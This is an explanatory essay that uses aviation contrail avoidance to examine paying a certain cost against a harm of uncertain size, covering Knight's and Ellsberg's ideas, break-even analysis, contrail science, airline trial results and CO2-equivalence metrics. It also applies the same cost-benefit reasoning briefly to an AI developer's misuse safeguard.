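# Paying a certain cost to avoid a harm of unknown size: contrail avoidance and AI precaution

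## What kind of decision is this?

Many activities have harmful by-products whose size nobody can state with confidence, while the measures against them are sure to have costs. A mitigation is any measure that reduces a harm, such as a filter on a chimney, a changed flight path or a control on what a piece of software will do. Deciding when to adopt a mitigation without knowing how much harm it will prevent is an old problem in decision theory, the economics of regulation and environmental law, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too. Aviation is an unusually well-documented example. Aircraft at cruising height sometimes leave behind long ice clouds that warm the climate. Airlines can steer around the air in which these clouds form, and researchers have tried to measure the uncertainty and work out how an airline should act under it.

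Suppose a night flight from the United States to Europe is due to pass through air so cold and humid that water vapour will freeze onto the soot in its exhaust. The resulting line of ice crystals, a contrail, will last for hours and trap heat. The aircraft could miss the humid layer by flying a little higher or lower, which is called contrail avoidance. In this example, it uses about 1% more fuel. The airline can be fairly sure it will burn the extra fuel, but not how much warming this will prevent.

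In the AI case, a developer about to release a model that might help someone break into computer networks can pay for a safeguard, such as a second model that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. The safeguard needs staff and computing power every month. Nobody has measured the misuse it would stop, which may already be happening on a small scale, may never happen, or may happen once and do serious harm.

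### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

Most later work starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is nearly unique. Neither the airline nor the developer is in an insurer's position, but the airline is closer because it flies the same route every night and could build up a record, while the developer releases a given model only once.

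Knight thought the distinction makes no difference to what a person does in one isolated case, because the person estimates the odds and treats the estimate like any other probability. Four decades later, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described bets in which many sensible people do not behave this way.

In one of them, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. The player then chooses between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow". Players very commonly choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. If P is the probability the player gives to each colour, preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow"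 implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). No set of probabilities fits both choices. In both favoured bets, the player knows the odds of winning, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

Ellsberg also used two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People typically didn't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but whichever colour it was, most preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and predicted that someone who didn't know the ratio would have to act as if the chances were equal.

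Ellsberg called the difference between the urns ambiguity, a quality of the information a person has about the odds. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on how far the sources agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if that evidence conflicts. People facing ambiguity often act as though the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates.

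The strength of this tendency is debatable. Ellsberg collected the answers informally, and when Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people become indifferent between such bets, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, they found aversion to ambiguity to be only a secondary phenomenon. A dislike of ambiguity also doesn't settle whether the airline should reroute, because keeping to the route causes warming of unknown size and rerouting burns fuel for a benefit of unknown size.

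Both cases are also harder than a bet on an urn, where everyone agrees what the possible outcomes are, how a draw produces them and what $100 is worth. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy, uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects causes to outcomes, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the outcomes. Contrails meet all three conditions. Scientists have not yet validated the models that estimate the warming from a single contrail, and they differ over the probabilities. How a few hours of strong warming compares with centuries of weak warming from carbon dioxide (CO2) depends on how much weight one gives to the distant future, which no measurement will settle. The AI developer is worse off because there is no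 agreed account of how a more capable AI model leads to more successful attacks.

### Existence, size, sign and effectiveness

"We don't know how bad it is" can cover four different kinds of ignorance, and they call for different responses.

The harm may not exist at all. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations of 477,923 flights over the North Atlantic in 2019. In those simulations, 48% of the flights produced no persistent contrail, so there was nothing to avoid. Similarly, an AI developer may take precautions with a model that nobody ever tries to use for an attack.

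If the harm exists, its size may be unknown and can vary greatly from case to case. About a tenth of the North Atlantic flights accounted for about 80% of the contrail energy, so an airline that knows the average still knows little about a particular flight.

We may also not know whether the effect is harmful at all. Contrails reflect sunlight as well as trapping heat, so some daytime contrails cool the planet, and in the same simulations 14% of flights had a net cooling effect. Rerouting one of these flights causes warming both by adding CO2 and by removing a cooling cloud. An AI safeguard can also increase the harm it is meant to prevent. Requests that look like preparation for an attack may come mostly from engineers testing their own networks, in which case blocking the requests could leave those networks easier to attack.

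The last factor is effectiveness, the share of the harm that the measure removes. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, report a trial by Google, American Airlines and others that randomly assigned routes either to a group in which flight planners could choose a contrail-avoiding plan or to a control group. On the 112 flights that flew such a plan as intended, satellite images showed a contrail rate 62% below that of the control group. Over all 1,232 eligible flights the reduction was 11.6%, mostly because planners released the avoiding plan for only 15.4% of them. The 62% figure is the relevant one for judging the manoeuvre, and the 11.6% figure for judging the programme. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance*, a 2026 summary of a modelling study, allows for an effectiveness of 25% to 100% for a future worldwide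 system.

### The break-even harm

Suppose for the moment that the sign is known. Let H be the expected harm if nobody acts, that is, each possible size of harm weighted by its probability. Let e be the fraction of that harm which the measure removes, and c the cost of the measure in the same units. The measure prevents an expected harm of e × H, so it is worth its cost if

e × H > c, or equivalently H > c/e.

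The quantity c/e is the break-even harm. Borella, Boucher and colleagues (2024) state the break-even condition for contrails in *The importance of an informed choice of CO2-equivalence metrics for contrail avoidance*: rerouting benefits the climate only if the avoided contrail warming exceeds the harm from the additional CO2.

The airline can measure harm as a fraction of the climate harm from the flight's own CO2. Rerouting burns 1% more fuel than the flight would otherwise use, so c = 0.01. If avoidance removes 60% of the contrail warming, close to what Sankar and colleagues observed on flights that followed the plan, then e = 0.6 and c/e is about 0.017. Rerouting therefore helps the climate if the contrail would do more than about 1.7% as much harm as the flight's CO2. For a flight that emits 200 tonnes of CO2, the extra fuel adds 2 tonnes, and rerouting helps if the contrail would do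 more harm than about 3.3 tonnes of CO2. Johansson and colleagues assumed that rerouting always prevents the contrail, so e = 1 and the break-even harm is 1%.

The break-even harm is not very sensitive to e. Across the 95% interval around the 62%, which runs from 47% to 75%, it falls only from about 2.1% to 1.3%. A low e matters more, since at 25% effectiveness the break-even harm is 4%. Because c and e have to describe the same set of flights, the 1% should not be divided by the trial's 11.6%. That figure covers all eligible flights, most of which never flew the avoiding plan and so burned no extra fuel for it.

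This calculation also leaves out the airline's fuel bill. Johansson and colleagues put airlines' 2019 fuel spending at $190 billion and aviation's CO2 emissions at 885 million tonnes, which works out to roughly $215 of fuel per tonne of CO2. One of their middle estimates of the climate damage is $510 per tonne. Adding the fuel cost to the climate damage raises the break-even harm from 1.7% to about 2.4%. The fuel bill would matter more with a lower estimate of climate damage.

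Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $10 million a year and removes half of the expected harm from one kind of misuse. The break-even harm is $10 million/0.5 = $20 million a year. A 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss would reach that figure, as would a 0.2% chance of a $10 billion loss. If the safeguard removes only a tenth of the harm, the break-even figure rises to $100 million. In this formula, e is the fraction of expected harm removed, which can differ from the fraction of incidents prevented. A filter that stops nine in ten casual requests may do little against the few skilled attackers who would cause most of the damage, so its e could be far below 0.9.

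### What the figure is good for

Regulators have used this method for years. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw United States federal regulation from 2009 to 2012, recommends "breakeven analysis" in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) for cases where an agency cannot put a number on a benefit. The agency works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then asks whether it is plausibly that large. One of his examples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million, a shortfall of at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of unpriced benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. Opponents of the rule then had to address whether those benefits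 were worth $200 million.

Under deep uncertainty, the method is appealing because people can agree on the decision without agreeing on the size of the harm. Johansson and colleagues put the worldwide ratio of contrail harm to CO2 harm at about 0.15, with a range from about 0.02 to 2. The ends of that range differ by a factor of a hundred, but both are above the threshold of 0.017, so for a fleet that resembled the average, people who believed either number would accept a 1% fuel penalty. When the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold, nobody has to supply probabilities. Sunstein accordingly finds the method easiest to apply when an agency can establish a lower or an upper bound. Comparison with harms that already have a price can also help. United States agencies value a statistical life at about $9 million, so the developer's $20 million a year corresponds to a little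 over two expected deaths a year. Without bounds or comparisons, the agency can at least state the conditions under which the measure would pay for itself. Critics can then dispute a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that "we are buying this because we think the expected harm exceeds $20 million a year."

The method gives no answer when the plausible range of harm includes values on both sides of the break-even point. A small change in the numbers is enough to cause this. In an earlier trial of 70 American Airlines flights, according to AVweb's *Contrail Avoidance Possible But Uses More Fuel*, avoidance cut contrails by 54% for about 2% more fuel, which puts the break-even harm at 3.7%. Someone who believes the harm is 2% would now reject avoidance, while someone who believes it is 15% would still accept it. The calculation is useful because it shows where they disagree, but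 it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Sunstein concedes that in rare cases regulators may simply have to "pick".

The decision is harder still when we don't know whether a contrail does harm or good. Suppose a contrail has a 70% chance of doing harm equal to 5% of the flight's CO2 harm and a 30% chance of doing the same amount of good. The expected harm is 2%, just over the 1.7% line, so the rule favours rerouting. But three times in ten, the airline would burn extra fuel to prevent a contrail that would have done good. Borella, Steer and colleagues (2026), in *Concept of risk-aware contrail avoidance strategies*, describe rerouting every flight with a favourable predicted balance as a common proposal, and point out how uncertain the predictions are. One can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing flights for which the direction of the effect is fairly clear. Sankar and colleagues chose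 eastbound flights to Europe, which cross the Atlantic mainly at night, when there is no sunlight for a contrail to reflect.

### How certain is the certain cost?

So far c has been a fixed number, but in practice it seldom is. The camera rule was certain to cost something, though the department's estimates went as high as $924 million. The cost of avoiding contrails is even more uncertain relative to its size. Sankar and colleagues measured a fuel difference of 0.02% on the 112 flights that followed the avoiding plan, with a 95% interval from −1.17% to +1.16%. That is compatible with a 1% penalty, no penalty or a small saving. No one has tried avoidance across a whole airspace, where flights moving out of humid air would crowd the remaining routes. *The Cost of Contrail Management*, a cost model from Contrails.org, assumes 0.3% more fuel across all flights, with 0.1% as its optimistic value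 and 0.5% as its pessimistic one.

The cost can also include a harm that lasts longer than the one it prevents. A contrail disappears within hours, but about 40% of the CO2 from the extra fuel will remain in the atmosphere after a century and about 20% after a thousand years. An airline that reroutes unnecessarily therefore adds a small, nearly permanent warming. The developer's safeguard also causes harm beyond its $10 million cost. Whenever it wrongly turns away a doctor or a security engineer, somebody outside the company goes without help, and that loss belongs in c even though it never appears in the company's accounts.

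## How uncertain is contrail warming, and what does avoiding it cost?

Scientists agree on how contrails form and on why most of them warm the planet. They disagree about how much, sometimes by large factors.

### How a contrail forms

Burning a kilogram of jet fuel produces about 1.2 kilograms of water vapour, which leaves the engine hot and mixed with particles, including soot a few tens of nanometres across. The exhaust cools as it mixes with outside air. If that air is cold enough, the mixture's relative humidity temporarily exceeds 100%, a condition known as the Schmidt-Appleman criterion. Vapour then condenses on the exhaust particles and the droplets freeze (*Revisiting Contrail Ice Formation*).

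The ice lasts only if the surrounding air is ice-supersaturated, meaning that its relative humidity measured against ice is above 100%. Air can be ice-supersaturated and still too dry for droplets to form, because water molecules escape less readily from ice than from liquid water. In drier air, the crystals turn back into vapour within minutes. In ice-supersaturated air, they take up vapour and grow, and the contrail spreads until nobody can tell it from natural cirrus cloud (Dean, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance*). Ice-supersaturated layers are often thin, so changing altitude by a few thousand feet may be enough to miss them.

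A contrail is an ice cloud that absorbs infrared radiation from the warmer ground and air below. Because the cloud is cold, it emits less of that energy to space, which warms the planet day and night. In daylight its crystals also reflect sunlight, which cools the planet. The net daytime effect depends on the height of the sun and on what lies below the contrail. The cooling is stronger over dark ocean, which would have absorbed the sunlight, than over bright cloud, which would have reflected much of it anyway.

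The net effect is therefore the difference between two larger quantities, so a modest error in either matters. Sonabend-W, Geraedts and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints on net radiative forcing confirm aviation contrail warming*, estimated both from satellite measurements over the Americas. They tracked where the wind carried each flight's exhaust over 12 hours, then compared the radiation leaving areas with more and less of this exhaust, adjusting for weather and background cloud. Per kilometre flown, they found 51.1 gigajoules of infrared warming and 17.3 of cooling from reflected sunlight, a net warming of 33.7 with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 47.8. CoCiP, the contrail model behind most avoidance studies, gave 57.8 and 30.2 for the same flights, a net warming of 27.5. The two methods agree that contrails warm on average, and roughly on the amount, but the satellite estimate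 of the cooling is 43% smaller. All six researchers work at Google, which also makes contrail forecasts. Because airlines do not choose routes at random, the result depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right weather variables.

### How much energy do all contrails trap?

The usual measure for the whole fleet is effective radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance after rapid adjustments in the atmosphere. *The contribution of global aviation to anthropogenic climate forcing* (Lee, Fahey and colleagues, 2020) estimates that in 2018 this was 57 milliwatts per square metre for contrails, with a 90% range of 17 to 98, and 34 for aviation's CO2, with a range of 29 to 40. The top of the contrail range is almost six times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for CO2. The CO2 figure counts what remains in the air from decades of flying, whereas the contrail figure counts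 only the clouds present that year.

The contrail range is also too narrow. Lee and colleagues had only a few independent climate models to work from, so they built up the uncertainty process by process, partly from expert judgement. Their estimate of the forcing before rapid adjustments was 111 milliwatts, plus or minus 70%. They then multiplied most of the model results by 0.42, mainly because contrails reduce natural cirrus. They thought the uncertainty in that factor was very large, but left it out of the range. They also left out contrails that form inside existing clouds, and including them would probably raise the estimate.

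Johansson and colleagues used the same factor, 0.42, and got less than half as much forcing. They started from 62 milliwatts for 2019, which the factor reduces to 26, with a range from 8.5 to 88. The two careful assessments differ because they start from different estimates of the unadjusted forcing.

### How much of that energy warms the surface?

A given forcing from contrails raises surface temperature less than the same forcing from CO2. Climate efficacy is the ratio between the two effects, so an efficacy of 0.5 means half as much surface warming per unit of forcing. Lee and colleagues took their 0.42 from three climate-model studies. Ponater and colleagues estimated an efficacy of 0.59 in 2005, and Rap and colleagues estimated 0.31 in 2010. The third study found that effective forcing was 35% of unadjusted forcing, which isn't strictly an efficacy because it doesn't include the temperature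 response.

Bickel, Ponater and colleagues (2025), in *Contrail Cirrus Climate Impact*, simulated spreading contrails in a climate model whose ocean can warm. They scaled air traffic far above real levels to make the effect stand out from the model's random weather, and compared it with a rise in CO2 that had the same unadjusted forcing. Contrails produced about 55% as much effective forcing as the CO2, and each unit of that effective forcing warmed the surface about 40% as much as a unit from CO2. Multiplying these two ratios gives roughly their reported efficacy of 0.21. In a talk on the simulations, Bickel (2025) reported warming of 0.2 K from contrails and 0.9 K from CO2.

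Clouds account for most of the difference. *The important role of feedback processes for contrail cirrus climate impact* (2025), by the same team, explains that CO2 warming thins out low and middle-level clouds, which lets in more sunlight and adds to the warming. Contrails also deposit their heat just beneath the cloud, high above the ground.

The statistical range around 0.21 is 0.10 to 0.32. This range covers only the noise in one model's simulations, and Bickel and colleagues say too little is yet known to quantify the systematic error. The earlier estimate of 0.59 is far outside the range.

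The efficacy of 0.21 applies to forcing before rapid adjustments, which is 111 milliwatts, and multiplying the two gives about 23 milliwatts. Lee and colleagues' 57 milliwatts already includes the adjustments, so multiplying it by 0.21 would deduct them twice. The matching efficacy for that figure is 0.4, which also gives about 23. Aviation's CO2 forcing is 34 milliwatts, so accounting for efficacy lowers the estimate of contrail warming from about 1.7 times that of CO2 to about 0.7 times. Combining the lowest forcing with the lowest efficacy gives 3 milliwatts, and combining the highest of each gives 60, though both extremes are unlikely.

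Some central estimates remain higher. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* puts warming from contrails in 2025 at 0.027 K, slightly above the 0.024 K from aviation's CO2. Without avoidance, it projects 0.054 K from contrails in 2050 (95% range 0.021 to 0.103 K), compared with 0.040 K from CO2. One of its authors works for Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation that runs Contrails.org and promotes avoidance.

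### Can anyone predict a single contrail?

An airline also has to predict which of tomorrow's flights will make a warming contrail, and that prediction depends first on the humidity forecast. Dean and colleagues scored forecasts of ice-supersaturated air on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Forecasts made shortly before departure scored about 0.4 when compared point by point with a later reconstruction of the same day's weather, and the score fell by about 0.1 for each extra day of lead time. A forecast that finds half of the ice-supersaturated air, and is right half the time when it predicts some, scores about a third. The reconstructions match measurements from aircraft about as poorly.

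One reason is a shortage of humidity measurements. According to *The Cost of Contrail Management*, only ten airliners in the world carry humidity sensors accurate enough for contrail conditions. *Understanding Contrail Management* (Andrews, Cathcart and colleagues, 2024), an overview for the research organisation RMI, calls the lack of accurate humidity data at cruising altitude the most significant source of remaining uncertainty.

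If the forecast is wrong, a rerouted aircraft may not climb or descend far enough to leave the humid layer, may change course to avoid a layer that isn't there, or may fly into humid air that it would otherwise have missed.

Dean and colleagues argue that forecasts are more useful for planning flights than their low scores suggest. A forecast that puts a humid region slightly too far east is scored as two errors, one where the region should have been and one where it was drawn. They found that most of these displacements were small. In their simulations, aircraft had to hold each altitude for a minimum time, which makes small displacements matter less. Planning with forecasts made 8 to 24 hours ahead then cut modelled contrail forcing by 80% to 90% and used less than 0.4% more fuel. However, they judged the routes against reconstructed weather, which has errors of its own, so the result shows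 that forecasts are stable enough to plan with but not how well they match the real sky. The lead authors work for Breakthrough Energy.

Even with a perfect humidity forecast, the contrail model would still be uncertain. How long a contrail lasts and how much radiation it blocks depend on how many ice crystals it starts with. Voigt, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Substantial aircraft contrail formation at low soot emission levels*, measured this number by flying a research aircraft behind an Airbus A321neo with modern "lean-burn" engines. The engines emitted about a thousandth as many soot particles as they did when forced into a rich-burn mode. The contrails still had about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ crystals per kilogram of fuel, roughly a thousand for every soot particle, although many researchers had hoped that less soot would mean fewer crystals. Theoretical predictions for such engines had ranged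 over a factor of 10,000. The crystals seem to have formed instead on much smaller particles, made from sulphur in the fuel and probably also from oil vapour. Most climate models had used very low crystal numbers for lean-burn engines, so they may have understated the warming from these aircraft.

### Which errors average out?

These layers of uncertainty behave differently when an airline reroutes many flights. Suppose the estimate for each flight has an error s that is the same for every flight, and a separate random error with standard deviation σ. Over N flights, the error in the average is

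√(s² + σ²/N).

If the random error in each flight's estimate has a standard deviation of 100% of the true value, averaging over 10,000 flights reduces it to 1%, but a 70% error shared by all the estimates stays at 70% however many flights there are.

All flights share any error in efficacy. If the true figure is 0.1, every rerouting avoids less warming than an airline using 0.42 expected. Errors in the structure of the contrail model are also mostly shared, at least among similar aircraft, as the lean-burn engines show. Errors in the location of humid regions are closer to random, but flights that cross the same weather system on the same night share the same bad forecast. A weather model that is consistently too dry at cruising height also produces a shared error, and Borella and colleagues correct the humidity field for this kind of error.

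The shared errors therefore mainly affect whether to run an avoidance programme at all, while the random errors mainly affect which flights to include. Years of rerouting would show how often the forecasts are wrong, but would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the efficacy. When Borella and colleagues calculate the risk for a flight, they include only the uncertainty in the weather forecast and in the settings of CoCiP. They leave out the uncertainty in the model's structure and in the efficacy because nobody can yet quantify it for individual flights.

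### A few flights do most of the damage

A small share of flights causes most contrail warming. Borella and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of flights form persistent contrails and that 2% to 5% cause 80% of the forcing. *Closing the Loop on Contrail Avoidance with Satellite Verification* (2026) gives 2% for the second figure, and The Next Web's *Cathay Pacific and Google partner on AI contrail avoidance for ultra-long-haul flights* gives 2% to 3%. If 3% of flights cause 80% of the warming, each of them causes, on average, about 27 times as much as the average flight (0.80/0.03), and each of the others causes about a fifth as much (0.20/0.97). Over the North Atlantic, the warming is spread more widely, across about a tenth of flights, because contrails form more readily there.

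This makes avoidance much cheaper, since an airline can leave nearly all its flights unchanged. But the percentages come from simulations, mostly with CoCiP, and a model can correctly estimate how concentrated the harm is while picking out the wrong flights. In a July 2026 reply to referees, Sankar and colleagues cite a test that used simple averages by season, latitude and time of day to choose 20% of persistent contrails. This caught 40% of the most strongly warming ones, twice as many as chance would, but missed the other 60%.

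### The American Airlines trial

The best evidence on real flights is still the randomised American Airlines trial, which ran for 17 weeks in 2025 with Google, Contrails.org and the flight-planning company Flightkeys. The team randomly reassigned routes to the avoidance and control groups every two or three weeks. In both groups, it kept only flights whose forecast contrail warming was equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of CO2, which left 2,404 flights.

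For the 1,232 flights in the avoidance group, the Flightkeys software drew up an extra route that treated contrail warming as a cost of $50 per tonne, alongside fuel and delay. The dispatcher, who plans the flight and shares responsibility for it with the pilots, could release that route or an ordinary one. After the trial, a program matched contrails in satellite images to the tracks of individual aircraft. Sankar and colleagues report these results, with reductions and fuel differences adjusted for aircraft type and 95% intervals in brackets:

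| Group | Flights | Share of distance with an observed contrail | Reduction against control | Fuel against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,172 | 5.9% | | |
| All eligible flights | 1,232 | 5.3% | 11.6% (2.1 to 20.3) | −0.55% (−1.06 to −0.03) |
| Avoiding plan released | 190 | 3.8% | 29.5% (9.7 to 46.0) | +0.30% (−0.65 to +1.28) |
| Avoiding plan flown as intended | 112 | 2.1% | 62.0% (47.1 to 75.3) | +0.02% (−1.17 to +1.16) |

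The 62% figure for the manoeuvre could be biased because dispatchers and pilots decided which flights ended up in the last row. Random assignment prevents this bias in the 11.6% figure for the whole programme. Dispatchers said they declined more often when they were busy, and bad weather both keeps them busy and may affect contrails. The team therefore also compared each of the 112 flown routes with the ordinary route the software had proposed for the same flight. The forecast contrail length was 49% lower on the flown routes, which suggests that the choice of flights explains at most a small part of the 62%.

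The 11.6% reduction looks too large for what the dispatchers did. They released the avoiding plan for 15.4% of eligible flights, and contrails on those flights fell by 29.5%, which should lower the rate for the whole group by about 4.5%. Much of the rest came from eligible flights that kept an ordinary plan. In the trial's unadjusted totals, these flights left an average of 239 kilometres of observed contrail, about 6% less than the 255 kilometres for control flights, though no one had released an avoiding plan for them. Chance, or differences in routes and weather between the groups, may explain this. An effect of 4.5% is well inside the trial's interval.

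All these percentages describe the length of contrail visible to a satellite. To estimate the warming avoided, Sankar and colleagues multiplied the observed lengths by CoCiP's average warming for contrails at that time of day, season and latitude. They estimated a reduction of 69.3% for the 112 flights that followed the plan and 13.7% for all eligible flights. One referee objected that a contrail's warming depends largely on the weather that day, so results based on averages were "more or less random". The team replied that they counted warming only where the satellite images showed a contrail, so the result mainly reflects the observed drop in contrails. They also added a second estimate by running CoCiP on ten versions of the actual weather forecast, which gave a reduction of 83.0% for the same 112 flights. The two estimates differ by about 14 percentage points, and both depend on CoCiP.

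Satellite images also miss faint and narrow contrails. If avoidance works less well on those, the true reduction is smaller than 62%. This may not matter much for the climate. Sankar and colleagues cite simulations in which, under clear skies, the contrails that were visible at some point made up 57% of the total length but caused 97% of the infrared warming.

The fuel results are less informative than they look. The eligible flights burned 0.55% less fuel than the control flights, a statistically significant difference, but the team doesn't attribute the saving to avoidance. By chance, 74% of control flights used the Boeing 777, which burns more fuel than the 787, compared with 50% of eligible flights. Even after adjusting for aircraft type, other differences between the groups could evidently shift the comparison by half a percentage point. The trial detected no significant fuel difference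 for the flights that followed the plan, but the team told a referee that it does not claim the penalty is zero. The top of the interval, 1.16%, is below the 2% in the earlier American Airlines trial, where pilots changed altitude at their own discretion, without software to balance contrail avoidance against fuel use.

Google has since run a trial with Cathay Pacific, which began in late 2025 and covered more than 80 flights. The Next Web reports a fall of about 40% in contrail warming, with more than half of it on the route between Hong Kong and Singapore. Google, which supplies the technology being tested, produced the 40% figure from its analysis of satellite images. The figure is also less directly observed than the 62%, because it depends on a comparison with the contrails the flights "would otherwise have made", which must be estimated.

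### Fuel and money across a fleet

Only a few flights need rerouting, so fuel use rises by a much smaller percentage across a whole fleet than on each rerouted flight. *The Cost of Contrail Management* describes a simulation of about 85,000 American Airlines flight plans in the Flightkeys software. Rerouting about 5% of flights, which typically used 1% to 3% more fuel each, removed 73% of the modelled warming and raised the airline's total fuel use by 0.11%. Sankar and colleagues cite fleet-wide increases of 0.1% to 0.2% from this and similar studies. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* gives only an upper limit, 2% for the fleet.

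The estimated penalty across the fleet depends heavily on how many flights are expected to need rerouting. Contrails.org takes the 2% penalty from the earlier trial, assumes that 5% of flights need rerouting, and gets 0.1% for the fleet. According to The Next Web, the trial's researchers used the same 2% to estimate a fleet-wide penalty of 0.3%, which implies rerouting 15% of flights.

Contrails.org assumes in its cost model that avoidance uses 0.3% more fuel. That comes to $732 million a year worldwide, or $19 per flight, including 15% for other rerouting costs. Forecasting, research and staff add about $50 million. Dividing the total by the warming avoided gives a central estimate of $1.75 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, with a range from $0.50 to $14. Google's figure is $5 to $25 per tonne. Contrails.org and Google both develop contrail avoidance and have reasons to want it to look cheap,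 as does Flightkeys, whose software produced the simulation.

The cost per tonne is also uncertain because it depends on the estimate of contrail warming. Contrails.org assumes that avoidance removes 70% of the warming from Lee and colleagues' central forcing estimate of 57 milliwatts per square metre. At the bottom of their range, 17 milliwatts, the same spending comes to about $6 per tonne. Also accounting for the weaker surface warming that Bickel and colleagues found raises the cost to about $15. That is still no more than the low end of the €14 to €61 per tonne that Dean and colleagues quote for reducing contrail warming with alternative fuels.

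Staff time may be the hardest cost to estimate. Contrails.org allows $15 million a year for it, enough for about 150 extra people worldwide, and says it can't improve the estimate without larger trials, such as the one now planned in British-controlled airspace over the Atlantic. In the American Airlines trial, some avoidance plans required climbs and descents in mid-flight, which dispatchers and crews preferred not to make. Others were hard to fit into the organised tracks across the Atlantic, because the software feature that normally helps with this did not work for contrail plans. Sankar and colleagues expect better software to help. Until it does, an airline that wants results closer to 62% than to 11.6% will have to pay for more of its dispatchers' time, and none of the estimates per tonne include the cost of that extra time.

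## Is contrail avoidance worth it on average?

The break-even calculation follows the simplest rule for decisions under uncertainty: act whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If rerouting a flight emits 2 extra tonnes of CO2 and has a 50% chance of preventing warming equivalent to 10 tonnes, but otherwise prevents none, its expected benefit is 5 tonnes, so it is worth doing. Half the time, the airline will emit the 2 tonnes for nothing. This is acceptable under the rule because the successes should outweigh the failures over thousands of flights, at least where the errors differ from flight to flight.

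An airline can apply the rule only if it measures both harms in the same unit. Contrails and CO2 act over very different lengths of time, so comparing them requires an exchange rate, called a CO2-equivalence metric.

### How many tonnes is a contrail?

The usual exchange rate is the global warming potential (GWP). For the contrail from a single flight, relative to that flight's CO2, it is

GWP = (heat trapped by the contrail × efficacy) / (heat trapped by the CO2 over H years).

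The time horizon, H, is the number of years over which trapped heat is counted. Borella and colleagues describe a typical contrail-forming flight that emits 53 tonnes of CO2 over 2,450 km of the North Atlantic. Its contrail traps about 71 terajoules, or 26 after multiplying by an efficacy of 0.37. The CO2 values in *A simple framework for assessing the trade-off* (Irvine, Hoskins and Shine, 2014) imply that the 53 tonnes trap about 21 terajoules in the first 20 years and 79 in the first 100. The contrail is therefore about 1.2 times as harmful as the CO2 on a 20-year horizon and a third as harmful on a 100-year horizon.

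Physics does not determine which time horizon to use. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change listed 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion". Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol, and Borella and colleagues suggest they may have seen it as a middle ground. A commentary in GreenAir News objects to the 20-year horizon because it leaves out most of the warming from a gas that lasts over a thousand years. That is a good objection for anyone who cares about the whole period, but someone who mainly wants to slow warming over the next two decades could still defend 20 years.

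But the choice of time horizon often makes no difference to whether the flight should reroute. The CO2 from burning 1% more fuel would trap about 0.2 terajoules of heat over 20 years or 0.8 over 100, while avoiding the contrail would prevent 26.

Borella and colleagues tested this on the 260,854 North Atlantic flights in their 2019 data that formed contrails. They used nine metrics, combining three time horizons (20, 50 and 100 years) with three measures: trapped heat, the temperature change at the end of the period, and the average temperature change over it. If avoidance always works and takes 1% more fuel, rerouting helps the climate for 69% of these flights when judged by the temperature change after 100 years, and for 76% when judged by the average change over 20 years. Whether rerouting helped depended on the choice of metric for only about 10% of flights, whose contrails were weak.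 The size of the benefit varied much more with the metric. Rerouting every contrail-forming flight would lower the temperature by 4.9 millionths of a degree after 20 years, but by only 1.9 millionths after 100. In a talk on the same work, *CO2 equivalence metrics and contrail avoidance*, Bellouin (2023) said that the choice of metric has a weak effect on the decision to reroute but a strong effect on the estimated benefit.

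The metric can still matter when the contrail estimate is low. Irvine and colleagues calculated how far a large jet could detour around a 100 km contrail before the extra CO2 cancelled the gain. The limit was 1,780 km using trapped heat over 20 years, 480 km using trapped heat over 100 years, and 70 km using the temperature after 100 years. One of their examples, a detour between New York and London, added only 22.5 km, which is within all three limits. However, low estimates of contrail forcing and efficacy cut the 1,780 km limit to 170 km. Cutting the 70 km limit in the same proportion leaves about 7 km, so the New York–London detour would do more harm than good when judged by the temperature after 100 years.

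### Putting a price on later damage

Economists usually replace the time horizon with a discount rate, which makes damage count for less the later it occurs. The social cost of a tonne of CO2 is the total future damage it causes, discounted to the present. They can calculate a contrail's social cost in the same way.

Johansson and colleagues did both with a modified version of DICE, economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. DICE links economic growth to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic losses. The team updated how the model handles greenhouse gases and ocean warming. They first used it to find the cheapest way to keep to a chosen temperature path. Then they held emissions cuts fixed, included climate damage, and calculated the loss of welfare from a little more CO2 or a little more trapped heat in 2020.

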